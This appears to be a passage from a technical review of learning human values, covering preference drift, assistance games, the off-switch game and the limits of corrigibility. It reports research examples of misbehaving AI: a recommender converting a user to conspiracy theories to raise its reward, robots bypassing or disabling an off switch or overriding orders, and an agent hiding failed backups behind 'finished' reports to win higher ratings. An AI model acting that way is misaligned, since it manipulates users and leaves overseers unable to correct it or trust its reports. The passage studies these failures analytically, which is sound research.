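For three of the five rules, an observer who ignored the learning did worse than one with no data. Knowing the rule always helped, but the observer still learned almost nothing from five choices when the rule was Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit. Observing someone who already knew their preferences gave a score of 1.55, higher than the score for any learner. Giles and Chan's finding that learners can be more informative came mostly from simulations with hundreds of demonstrations and visible outcomes, so we shouldn't expect it to hold for a few clicks.

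One remedy is to let people practise before recording their choices. Giles and Chan's results support this, because mistaking a learner for an expert did the most harm in the earliest demonstrations. Practice suits overseers, who can judge some trial answers before their verdicts count. But a new user expects good answers immediately, and if the assistant ignores her first ten choices, it may have no others to learn from.

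### Adding learning rules to a fixed list

A fixed list of types can accommodate a learner if each type specifies how the person learns as well as what they value. The observer tracks what each type would have learned so far, uses that to calculate the probability of the next choice, and updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule. Giles and Chan's algorithm works this way. After each demonstration, it calculates the rewards the person would have received under each hypothesis and uses them to update what the person would know under that hypothesis.

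Suppose a new user picks lengths at random until she has read at least one answer of each length, then behaves like THOROUGH or BRIEF. These two learning types and the two settled types make four, each with a prior probability of 25%.

| Type | Probability after long, long, long | Probability after short, short, short, long, long, long |
|---|---|---|
| Settled THOROUGH | 66.5% | 8.1% |
| Settled BRIEF | 1.0% | 8.1% |
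| Learning THOROUGH | 16.2% | 78.9% |
| Learning BRIEF | 16.2% | 4.9% |

After three longer picks in a row, the combined odds on the two THOROUGH types are only 4.8 to 1, rather than 64 to 1, because a learner who has never tried a short answer would make those picks by chance. In the last column, the user picked each length three times, so the original two types would leave the odds even. With the longer list of types, the order of the picks also matters, and the THOROUGH types have a combined probability of 87%.

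Allowing for learning makes the list of possible types much longer. With five learning rules, three starting expectations and four learning speeds, two types become 120, and the 25 reward functions from the grid simulation become 1,500. If enjoyment varies from one occasion to the next and the observer can't see it, the observer also has to consider the different experiences each type might have had. If she either liked or didn't like each of ten films, there are 1,024 possible histories, although a learner who remembers only averages would treat many of them alike. Giles and Chan leave inferring the learning rule itself to future work.

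The list may omit the way this particular person learns. It also assumes that her values stay the same. Three short picks followed by three long ones would fit even better if she had changed from BRIEF to THOROUGH.

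## Tracking values that change

None of the observers described so far allows for a change in the chooser's values, and this leads to larger errors the longer an observer has known someone.

Suppose a user behaves like THOROUGH for her first 20 choices, picking the longer answer 16 times and the shorter one 4 times. The odds favoring THOROUGH over BRIEF are then 4¹², or about 17 million to 1. If her values change and she starts behaving like BRIEF, about four of every five new choices divide the odds by 4 and the fifth multiplies them by 4, so the odds take about 20 choices to return to even. An observer that assumes fixed values therefore needs roughly as many choices after a change as it saw before it, so an assistant that someone had used for two years would take about two more years to catch up.

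### Allowing for a switch

The observer can instead assume that before each choice there is a small chance, say 5%, that the user has switched to the other type. If p is the probability of THOROUGH after the last choice, the probability just before the next one is

q = 0.95 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9 × p

The new choice then updates q by Bayes' rule as usual. A longer pick turns q into 4q / (1 + 3q), and a shorter pick turns it into q / (4 − 3q).

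During a long run of longer picks, each pick raises the probability and each allowance for a switch lowers it again. The two effects balance when

q = 0.05 + 0.9 × 4q / (1 + 3q)

which rearranges to 3q² − 2.75q − 0.05 = 0. The positive solution is about 0.93, so the observer never becomes more certain than that about the next choice. Because its confidence is limited, it can change its mind quickly.

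| Choice after a long run of longer picks | Probability of THOROUGH before the choice | After the choice |
|---|---|---|
| First shorter pick | 93.5% | 78.1% |
| Second shorter pick in a row | 75.3% | 43.2% |
| Third shorter pick in a row | 43.9% | 16.4% |

Allowing for change makes the observer more likely to misjudge users whose values stay the same. A THOROUGH user picks the shorter answer a fifth of the time, so she will eventually pick two in a row by chance, and the observer will then think she is more likely to be BRIEF. If the observer assumes a smaller chance of a switch, it makes this error less often but responds more slowly to real changes.

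| Assumed chance of a switch | Highest probability before a choice | Shorter picks in a row that bring it below half | Average wait for such a run after a real change to BRIEF | Average wait for such a run from a THOROUGH user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.5% | 2 | 3 choices | 30 choices |
| 1% | 98.7% | 3 | 5 choices | 155 choices |

This filter is a case of the *fixed-share* algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998. As *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes it, the observer keeps its current beliefs with probability 1 − α and otherwise restarts from the prior. With two equally likely types, α = 10% gives a 5% chance of a switch, because half of the restarts land on the same type. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating at α = 0, while at α = 1 the observer forgets everything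 after each choice, which would suit someone whose type is redrawn at every step.

### Gradual drift and old data

A switching model suits a user whose values change suddenly, such as someone who starts a new job and no longer has time to read. Other users change gradually, and one whose reward difference for longer answers slides from +1.39 to −1.39 over a year matches neither THOROUGH nor BRIEF for much of that year.

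An observer that represents a user's preference between two lengths as a single number, the reward difference, can allow for change by adding a little uncertainty to its estimate before each choice. Suppose the reward difference typically moves by 0.1 between choices, or about 1 over 100 choices because moves in opposite directions partly cancel. If the user picks her preferred length 80% of the time, the standard error levels off at about 0.5, no matter how many choices the observer sees. If her values were fixed, it would fall to 0.35 after 50 choices and 0.11 after 500.

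*Discounting* is simpler and needs no model of how people change. At each step, the observer multiplies the weight of every old choice by a factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the odds for our user return to even about six choices after the change, instead of 20. With a *sliding window* that keeps only the last ten choices, this takes about five. Both methods limit how much the observer can learn. At γ = 0.9, even an endless record carries only as much weight as ten new choices.

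Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) apply discounting to direct preference optimisation in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies each comparison's term in the training objective by γ^age. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using data spread over 100 time steps with simulated changes in preference.

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey answers drift from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, ordinary DPO about 55% |
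| Labels switch abruptly from one reward model to another | NS-DPO ahead by up to 20 points when the switch is recent and affects most pairs |
| Labels move gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | NS-DPO ahead by over 10 points |
| No change | No difference |

Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, barely helped. In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window reached about the same accuracy as discounting but took more training.

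Discounting appears harmless in the last row of the table, where nothing changes, but these experiments used 10,000 or more comparisons. With 20 comparisons from one person, discarding half the evidence makes the estimate worse. The tests that moved from helpfulness to safety also set γ using the date of the change, which an assistant doesn't know, so that comparisons from before an abrupt switch had less than 1% of the weight of the newest. Son and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss from drifting preferences that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much in standard results for fixed preferences.

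Discounting old observations also discards information that is still true. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) point out in *PEARL* that a user who starts wanting detailed answers instead of concise ones hasn't stopped caring about accuracy. Their system chooses among answers from several language models and learns the user's rating only for the answer it shows. It tracks its uncertainty separately for different combinations of features, and each rating lowers the uncertainty about the features of the answer shown. If its predicted rating is off by more than that user's recent average error, PEARL raises the uncertainty about those features in proportion to the square of the error and leaves the rest unchanged.

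In tests on PRISM with simulated changes in preference, PEARL scored 4 points higher than a system that always showed its predicted best answer, and 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and discounting. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, while picking answers at random scored 0.537. When preferences stayed the same, PEARL did about as well as always showing the predicted best answer. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that no fixed rate of trying alternatives can suit every user, because a low rate is slow to discover changes and a high rate keeps giving stable users worse answers. PEARL therefore experiments more with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly. But it applies its correction in about 40% of interactions, so much of what it responds to is probably noise.

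Updating a shared model for one user can also harm users whose preferences are stable. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a recommender for a user whose taste has moved from clothing to electronics makes it forget the preferences of users whose tastes haven't changed.

### Changed values, new information, context or noise

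Suppose a user picks three longer answers and then three shorter ones. The three shorter picks are 64 times as likely if she switched from THOROUGH to BRIEF just before them as they are if she stayed THOROUGH. With a 5% prior chance of a switch at that moment, the odds that she switched are only 3.4 to 1.

A user who really has switched to choosing shorter answers may still have the same values. She may have learned that the short answers contain the same facts, or started reading on her phone. If a change in values and each of these alternatives would all lead her to pick the shorter answer 80% of the time, observing more choices of the same kind can't show which one happened.

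Different choices can help, especially if the observer records the circumstances.

| Explanation | A useful further observation | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Several more comparisons of the same kind | She goes back to longer answers |
| Changed context | A comparison at her desk instead of on her phone | She picks the longer answer there |
| New information | A short answer that leaves out facts the long one includes | She picks the longer answer |
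| Changed value | All of the above | She keeps picking the shorter answer |

The assistant could also ask her why, but her answer depends on how it asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger, arousal and scarcity alter what people choose, and that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Preferences also vary with whether people are asked to choose, rate or price the options. Choosing can also change a preference, particularly a weak one, because people often value an option more after choosing it. An observer that keeps giving someone choices to test whether their preferences have changed may therefore contribute to the change.

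Some recent systems try to separate these causes. *SPRInG* (2026) updates a personal model only on interactions that look new relative to what the model has learned, to avoid training on noise. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) deals with context. It keeps five plain-language descriptions of what a user might want and reweights them after each choice by how well each predicted it. It stores the descriptions by topic, and treats one as a lasting preference only after it has explained the user's choices across several topics. This is useful for the user who wants long answers only about medicine, whose change of subject could otherwise look like a change of mind. For 50 PRISM users, HyperTrace predicted 61% of choices after 20 turns, compared with 54% for the next best method, but this result doesn't show that it can recognise a changed value.

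### When the observer causes the change

In the cases so far, the user's values have changed without the assistant's influence. An assistant or recommender also affects what people come to want, and it may do better on its own measure of success by changing people than by serving them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of possible *cognitive states* θ, each with its own reward function R_θ, and an action by the AI system can move the person from one to another:

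P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count satiation or a new belief as a change in reward, but they accept that current methods can't reliably separate these from preferences.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He comes to believe the theories if the system shows them to him, and stops believing them if it does nothing.

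| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's reactions over H steps, scoring each one by the values he holds at that step. Doing nothing scores 10 per step, for a total of 10 × H. Always showing conspiracy theories scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each step after that, for a total of −100 + 100 × (H − 1).

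| Steps | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob. A designer can unintentionally produce this policy by assuming that Bob's preferences are fixed, treating his clicks as readings of a single reward function, and training the system to maximise their sum. The clicks he makes after his conversion then count as evidence that the system serves him well, although he would have objected to every one of them when he first opened the app. Judged by his original preferences, the policy scores −1,000 over ten steps.

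Even if Bob's initial dislike were ten times as strong, converting him would still give a higher total from the 13th step on. But adding up the points assumes that a point for Bob before he is converted is worth the same as a point for him afterward. Choices can't establish that, just as they can't establish that a point for one user is worth the same as a point for another.

The worry that a system might change its users' preferences began with recommenders. In 2019 YouTube was exploring training that took longer-term effects into account, partly to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses users' trust later. Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping systems focused on immediate results, so that they couldn't benefit from changing their users. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues used simulated users' histories to learn how recommendations shift preferences, and looked for ways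 to penalise those shifts. Farquhar and colleagues studied training that gives a system no incentive to shift preferences, also in 2022. This approach is safe only if preferences are hard to shift by accident, a condition their own simulated recommender didn't meet. These experiments show that a system could learn to shift simulated users' preferences, but they don't measure how often real recommenders do so.

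There is better evidence that AI can change real people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue. It also cites a 2024 study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. The second result is the reverse of Bob's case, and most people would probably approve of it.

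### Eight objectives and how each fails

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions a system should maximise. The third column shows what happens to Bob under each rule over three or more steps if he starts as a non-believer.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converted | Pays the system to create people who are easier to please |
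| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Ignores every earlier self, so converting Bob pays even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Can lock in early views, and would keep Bob a believer if he began as one |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still push them in bad directions |
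| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Left alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Left alone | Still favours clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Someone has to decide which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Left alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

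ParetoUD first discards any policy that some possible self would consider worse than doing nothing. It then picks one of the remaining policies such that switching to any other could help one self only by hurting another.

Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, but they differ on other examples. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. Under the initial, natural-shifts and myopic objectives, the system pushes him into poetry because he wants it before he has tried it. The initial-reward system then keeps him writing, even though he later rates each step at −10. The two most cautious objectives would not push him into poetry, but they would also rule out a lot of useful help.

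Diana is lying on the sofa, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge while she is tired but welcomes it once she has started. Carroll and colleagues give her the same reward values as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no objective that depends only on those values can do both. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the reward functions, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether the person had asked for help in advance.

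### Which preferences should count

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then months later tells it to forget that and order a burger. One reason to follow her initial preference is that she made the request to bind her later self. Following it also gives the assistant less to gain from wearing down her resolve. But this rule would hold her to her earlier view even if she had good reason to change it. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient endorsed at the first session could keep encouraging the unhealthy thinking that brought him to therapy.

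One reason to follow Alice's *current* preference is that she is the one who will eat the burger, and overruling her is paternalistic. The objection is that the assistant may have produced that preference. If it had learned that soothing her worries about her health earned better ratings than reminding her of them, it would have partly caused her wish for a burger.

A person's later preferences draw on the most experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't assess beforehand, and Tomašev and colleagues take this as a reason not to hold people to their present values. But later approval can't justify an influence that produced the approval. Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which people decide by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. Someone still has to set the weights, and an assistant that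 influences a person's future values can change the result.

Two proposals from 2026 shift attention from the preferences to the way they change. Tomašev and colleagues model what happens when many people rely on personal assistants while social conditions move. The user's values V follow conditions E at a rate w, and the assistant pulls them back towards its own model M of the user with strength α. The assistant updates that model at a rate λ:

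new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

Leaving out friends' influence and random exploration, suppose conditions move by a steady amount v at each step. Then M trails V by v/λ, and V trails E by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the user falls three times as far behind as she would without the assistant. If the assistant updates a fifth as fast, at λ = 0.02, she falls 11 times as far behind. If it never updates, it keeps pulling her towards the values she had when she first used it, which Tomašev and colleagues call *value lock-in*. She may not notice, because in their model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both differ from everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change.

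Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumption that each environment has an optimal set of values, so that falling behind always counts as a loss. Someone who resists a cruel new norm would score badly, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance is sometimes morally necessary and say they make no ethical prescriptions. Faster updating also doesn't distinguish values the user reached by herself from values an advertiser or the assistant gave her.

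Kanwal and Tran would make that distinction central. They want designers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that changes are coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, leave people more capable, and are ones people endorse on reflection. This is a version of the view that a preference counts if it came about through a *legitimate process*. On this view, Diana's nudge could be acceptable and Bob's conversion wrong, provided the designer also records how the system exerted its influence. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately, and that no system that structures people's choices is neutral.

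This is dangerous because it gives developers authority over what people come to want, and many developers profit from the result. The criteria also need interpretation. For example, a religious conversion may be inconsistent with someone's earlier values without being a mistake. Endorsement on reflection is hard to use as a test because Bob would reject the change if asked beforehand but might sincerely endorse it afterwards.

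## Deciding when to act, ask or defer

Once an observer has a posterior over what someone values, it has to decide what to do with it. Suppose an assistant is about to email a client on a user's behalf and can send a long version or a short one. Sending the version she wants is worth 1 to her. Sending the wrong one costs her 20, because nobody can recall the email. After a few choices, the odds that she is THOROUGH are 16 to 1, so sending the long version has an expected value of

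(16/17) × 1 − (1/17) × 20 = −0.24

The assistant would do better to send nothing, which is worth 0. It could also ask her which version she wants. If she always answers correctly and the interruption subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

In general, a reliable question is worth asking whenever the probability of a mistake is above

cost of the question / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

For the email, this is 0.1/21, or about 0.5%, which means odds of 209 to 1. Starting from even odds, three picks of the longer option in a row give odds of 64 to 1, so the assistant should still ask. A fourth raises the odds to 256 to 1, so the assistant should send the email. For an ordinary answer, where the loss from a wrong length is only 1, odds of 19 to 1 are enough.

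A question is worth less when its answer is less reliable. Suppose the assistant can only show her a long and a short sample, and she picks the one that matches her type 80% of the time. If she picks the long one, the odds rise to 64 to 1 and sending the long email is worth 0.68. If she picks the short one, the odds fall to 4 to 1 and the assistant should send nothing. On average, the question is worth 0.42 after subtracting the penalty for asking, which is still better than acting at once.

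This calculation requires knowing how large the gain and the loss would be. A person's choices may never reveal this, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for no-regret learners. In practice, a designer usually has to decide how bad a mistake would be.

The calculation also requires a reliable probability. For the user who picked 60 longer answers out of 100, the odds on THOROUGH reached about a trillion to one, and at those odds no question seems worth even a slight inconvenience. If she actually wants the short version 40% of the time, sending the long one is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4, while asking would still be worth 0.9.

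The assistant should ask when the user is new and a mistake would be serious. It can't yet rely on its track record instead of its posterior, because it would need about 630 correct predictions in a row to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.5%.

### Assistance games

So far the user has only answered questions, but she could also change her behaviour to help the assistant understand her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an *assistance game*. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on weights w that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over w and updates it as it watches her.

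The robot's goal is to maximise the user's reward, not to adopt her tastes. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself. Because they share the reward, she benefits from teaching the robot and it benefits from learning, so a designer doesn't have to add either as a separate goal.

In the paper's example, a robot watches a person choose whether to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth w to the person and a staple 1 − w, and the robot initially considers every w from 0 to 1 equally likely.

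Suppose w is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes she is working alone would then infer that w is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. Those are worth 45.9 to her, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. The same reasoning applies whenever w is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

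Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In this game, people have a reason to act differently if the robot makes that assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations designed to teach led to significantly better robot behaviour than demonstrations that simply maximised reward.

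### Should the robot expect to be taught?

A robot that ignores the possibility of teaching can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

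Suppose the robot is 80% sure that she wants the second shape, but she wants the first. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the second shape would do this half the time, so the odds on the second shape only fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and completed the same wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the second shape, she can't get the first, whichever move she makes.

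Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead treats her move as a deliberate signal. It assumes that someone who wanted the second shape would put her block on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. If she is nearly perfectly rational and does signal this way, the robot correctly infers which shape she wants, whatever its initial beliefs.

But people may not be signalling. Suppose 80% of people want the second shape, and those who don't signal choose randomly between its two equally good moves.

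| | Robot assumes no signals | Robot expects signals |
|---|---|---|
| Person signals | Right shape 80% of the time | 100% |
| Person doesn't signal | 80% | 60% |

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that a robot does better when it fails to expect teaching from a person who teaches than when it expects teaching from a person who doesn't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. That control is useful only to someone who knows how the robot will interpret her moves, so it is safer to ask a new user which shape she wants.

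### The off-switch game

The most direct way to correct a robot is to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot that maximises a person's reward would let her do so. The robot can act immediately, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

In the email example, sending the long version is worth 1 if the user is THOROUGH and −20 if she is BRIEF, and stopping it is worth 0. Suppose she knows which she is and never makes a mistake, so she allows the email if she is THOROUGH and stops it if she is BRIEF. At odds of 16 to 1 in favor of THOROUGH, waiting for her decision is worth 16/17, or about 0.94, on average, while sending the email immediately is worth −0.24. The robot has a reason to wait because her decision depends on something the robot doesn't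 know.

People make mistakes, so the last column assumes she follows the logit rule with β = 1. She then stops a disastrous email almost every time, but also stops a good one 27% of the time.

| Odds on THOROUGH | Act immediately | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | −0.24 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 64 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 256 to 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
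| 1.1 trillion to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

If the person never errs, waiting for her is never worse than acting. With a more realistic person, the robot should wait at odds of 64 to 1 but bypass her at 256 to 1. Bypassing the person is sometimes clearly right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

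If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the overseer is to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random, regardless of the action's value. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the overseer is responsive, and less reason when she interrupts often.

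A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified waited more readily but produced less value, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

### A machine with nothing left to learn

The last row of the table raises an objection. As a machine learns more about someone, it becomes more certain and has less reason to defer. If it is completely certain, deferring is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources instead of by deferring, and then decide for itself whether to act.

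One reply is that people know things about the world that the machine doesn't. Even if the assistant knows exactly which emails the user likes, the user may have just heard that the client has died. The assistant can therefore still learn from her decision to stop an email, provided it allows for this possibility.

Another reply is that a machine that has really learned her values no longer needs correcting. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give this some support in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, where they prove that, with a correct model, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and does better if the person sometimes errs. Suppose a THOROUGH user orders the short answer by mistake a fifth of the time. Each mistake leaves her 1.39 worse off, so a robot that knows her type gains an average of 0.28 per answer by ignoring those orders, but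 it then obeys only 80% of what she says.

The argument depends on the model being correct, which the robot's certainty doesn't establish. Suppose the robot is certain that our user is THOROUGH, but she wants long answers about medicine and short ones about everything else. The robot always gives a long answer, which is right only for the 66 medical questions out of 100. Her orders match what she wants on 80 of the 100, so she would be better off with a robot that obeyed her.

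### When the model is wrong

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Robots whose models left out things people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient robots. Adding irrelevant features to the models made robots more obedient, and they still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

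They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a reward function fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. If these functions would often have led it to disobey, the robot probably has the wrong features, so it keeps obeying from then on. In simulation, this improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them otherwise.

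Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this test misses other errors. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one. The robot predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the test, but it may then always carry out the worse action, in which case it never shuts down if shutting down was the better one.

In Carey's main examples, the robot's reward function can have a bug. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she could ever gain.

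Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more reward from continuing than from stopping. A wrong prior can have the same effect. Suppose a robot's prior includes only people for whom its action is worth 1 or 2. However often someone presses the switch, the robot can only conclude that the action is worth 1 to her and that she keeps pressing by mistake.

Programming the robot to shut down on command helps, provided it can't avoid the switch. The person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But if another route bypasses the point where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down instead of doing its job. If the reward only matches what the robot expects from continuing, the robot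 still avoids the switch whenever doing so brings even a small benefit.

Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. His examples show that uncertainty about rewards doesn't guarantee safe shutdown. However, he chose the numbers to make the games unwinnable, so we can't use them to estimate how often real systems would fail.

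*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Someone who can't rank political freedom against financial security has no true w for the robot to learn. The robot could still defer to her on that choice, but its designer would need a reason other than uncertainty about w to build this in.

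### Scaling up assistance games

Early experiments with assistance games used around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer it from what she builds. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

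PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, barely helped. Early in training, it placed most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates inference from planning. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The next table shows results with a simulated person on houses not seen in training.

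| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with real people. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed others like them.

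These results show that an assistant can act usefully without listing every goal separately. They are weaker evidence about inferring values, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and every participant had an exact plan to follow. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game. They propose using assistance games to train language models, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. This would encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions, but the approach depends on the simulated user behaving like a real one.

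In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. Their algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better on an ordinary task.

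### Overseers who see only part of what happened

An overseer often has to judge what a machine has done without seeing all of it, so her ratings depend on what she believes happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper by Lang and colleagues, is about this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues cite it to support the point that people can rate unhelpful actions highly, which rewards deception.

Suppose an agent backs up an overseer's files and succeeds 60% of the time. A successful backup is worth 1 to her. A failure is worth 0 if the agent reports it, because she can run the backup again, and −2 if it doesn't. One version of the agent reports failures, and the other always writes "finished". When she sees "finished" from the second version, she is 95% sure the backup worked, and she rates the result by its expected value.

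| Agent | Her average rating | Real average value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always writes "finished" | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.20 |

An observer that treats ratings as direct measurements of value will conclude that hiding failures is better. More ratings won't correct this unless the rater finds out about the missing backups.

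An overseer who sees only part of an agent's work can also reward unnecessary display. Suppose an agent always succeeds, but without a progress report the overseer is only 90% sure of this. If she values success at 1 and failure at −2, she rates the work 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. A report that takes up 0.1 worth of her time makes her certain and raises the rating to 0.9, although it lowers the real value from 1 to 0.9.

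An observer that knows what she believed can correct for it. If she was 95% sure of success and a success is worth 1, a rating of 0.85 implies that an unreported failure is worth (0.85 − 0.95)/0.05 = −2, the correct value. But the result depends heavily on the observer's estimate of her belief. If the observer thinks she was 90% sure, it infers −0.5. If it thinks she was 80% sure, it infers +0.25, so hiding a failure looks better than reporting it. Checking some backups directly would be much more reliable than estimating her belief.

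### Approval and values

An overseer may approve of something that doesn't serve her values, even when she sees everything relevant. Inferring her values means working out what she would want if she understood the situation. Her rating is only evidence of that, so predicting it is not the same as inferring her values.

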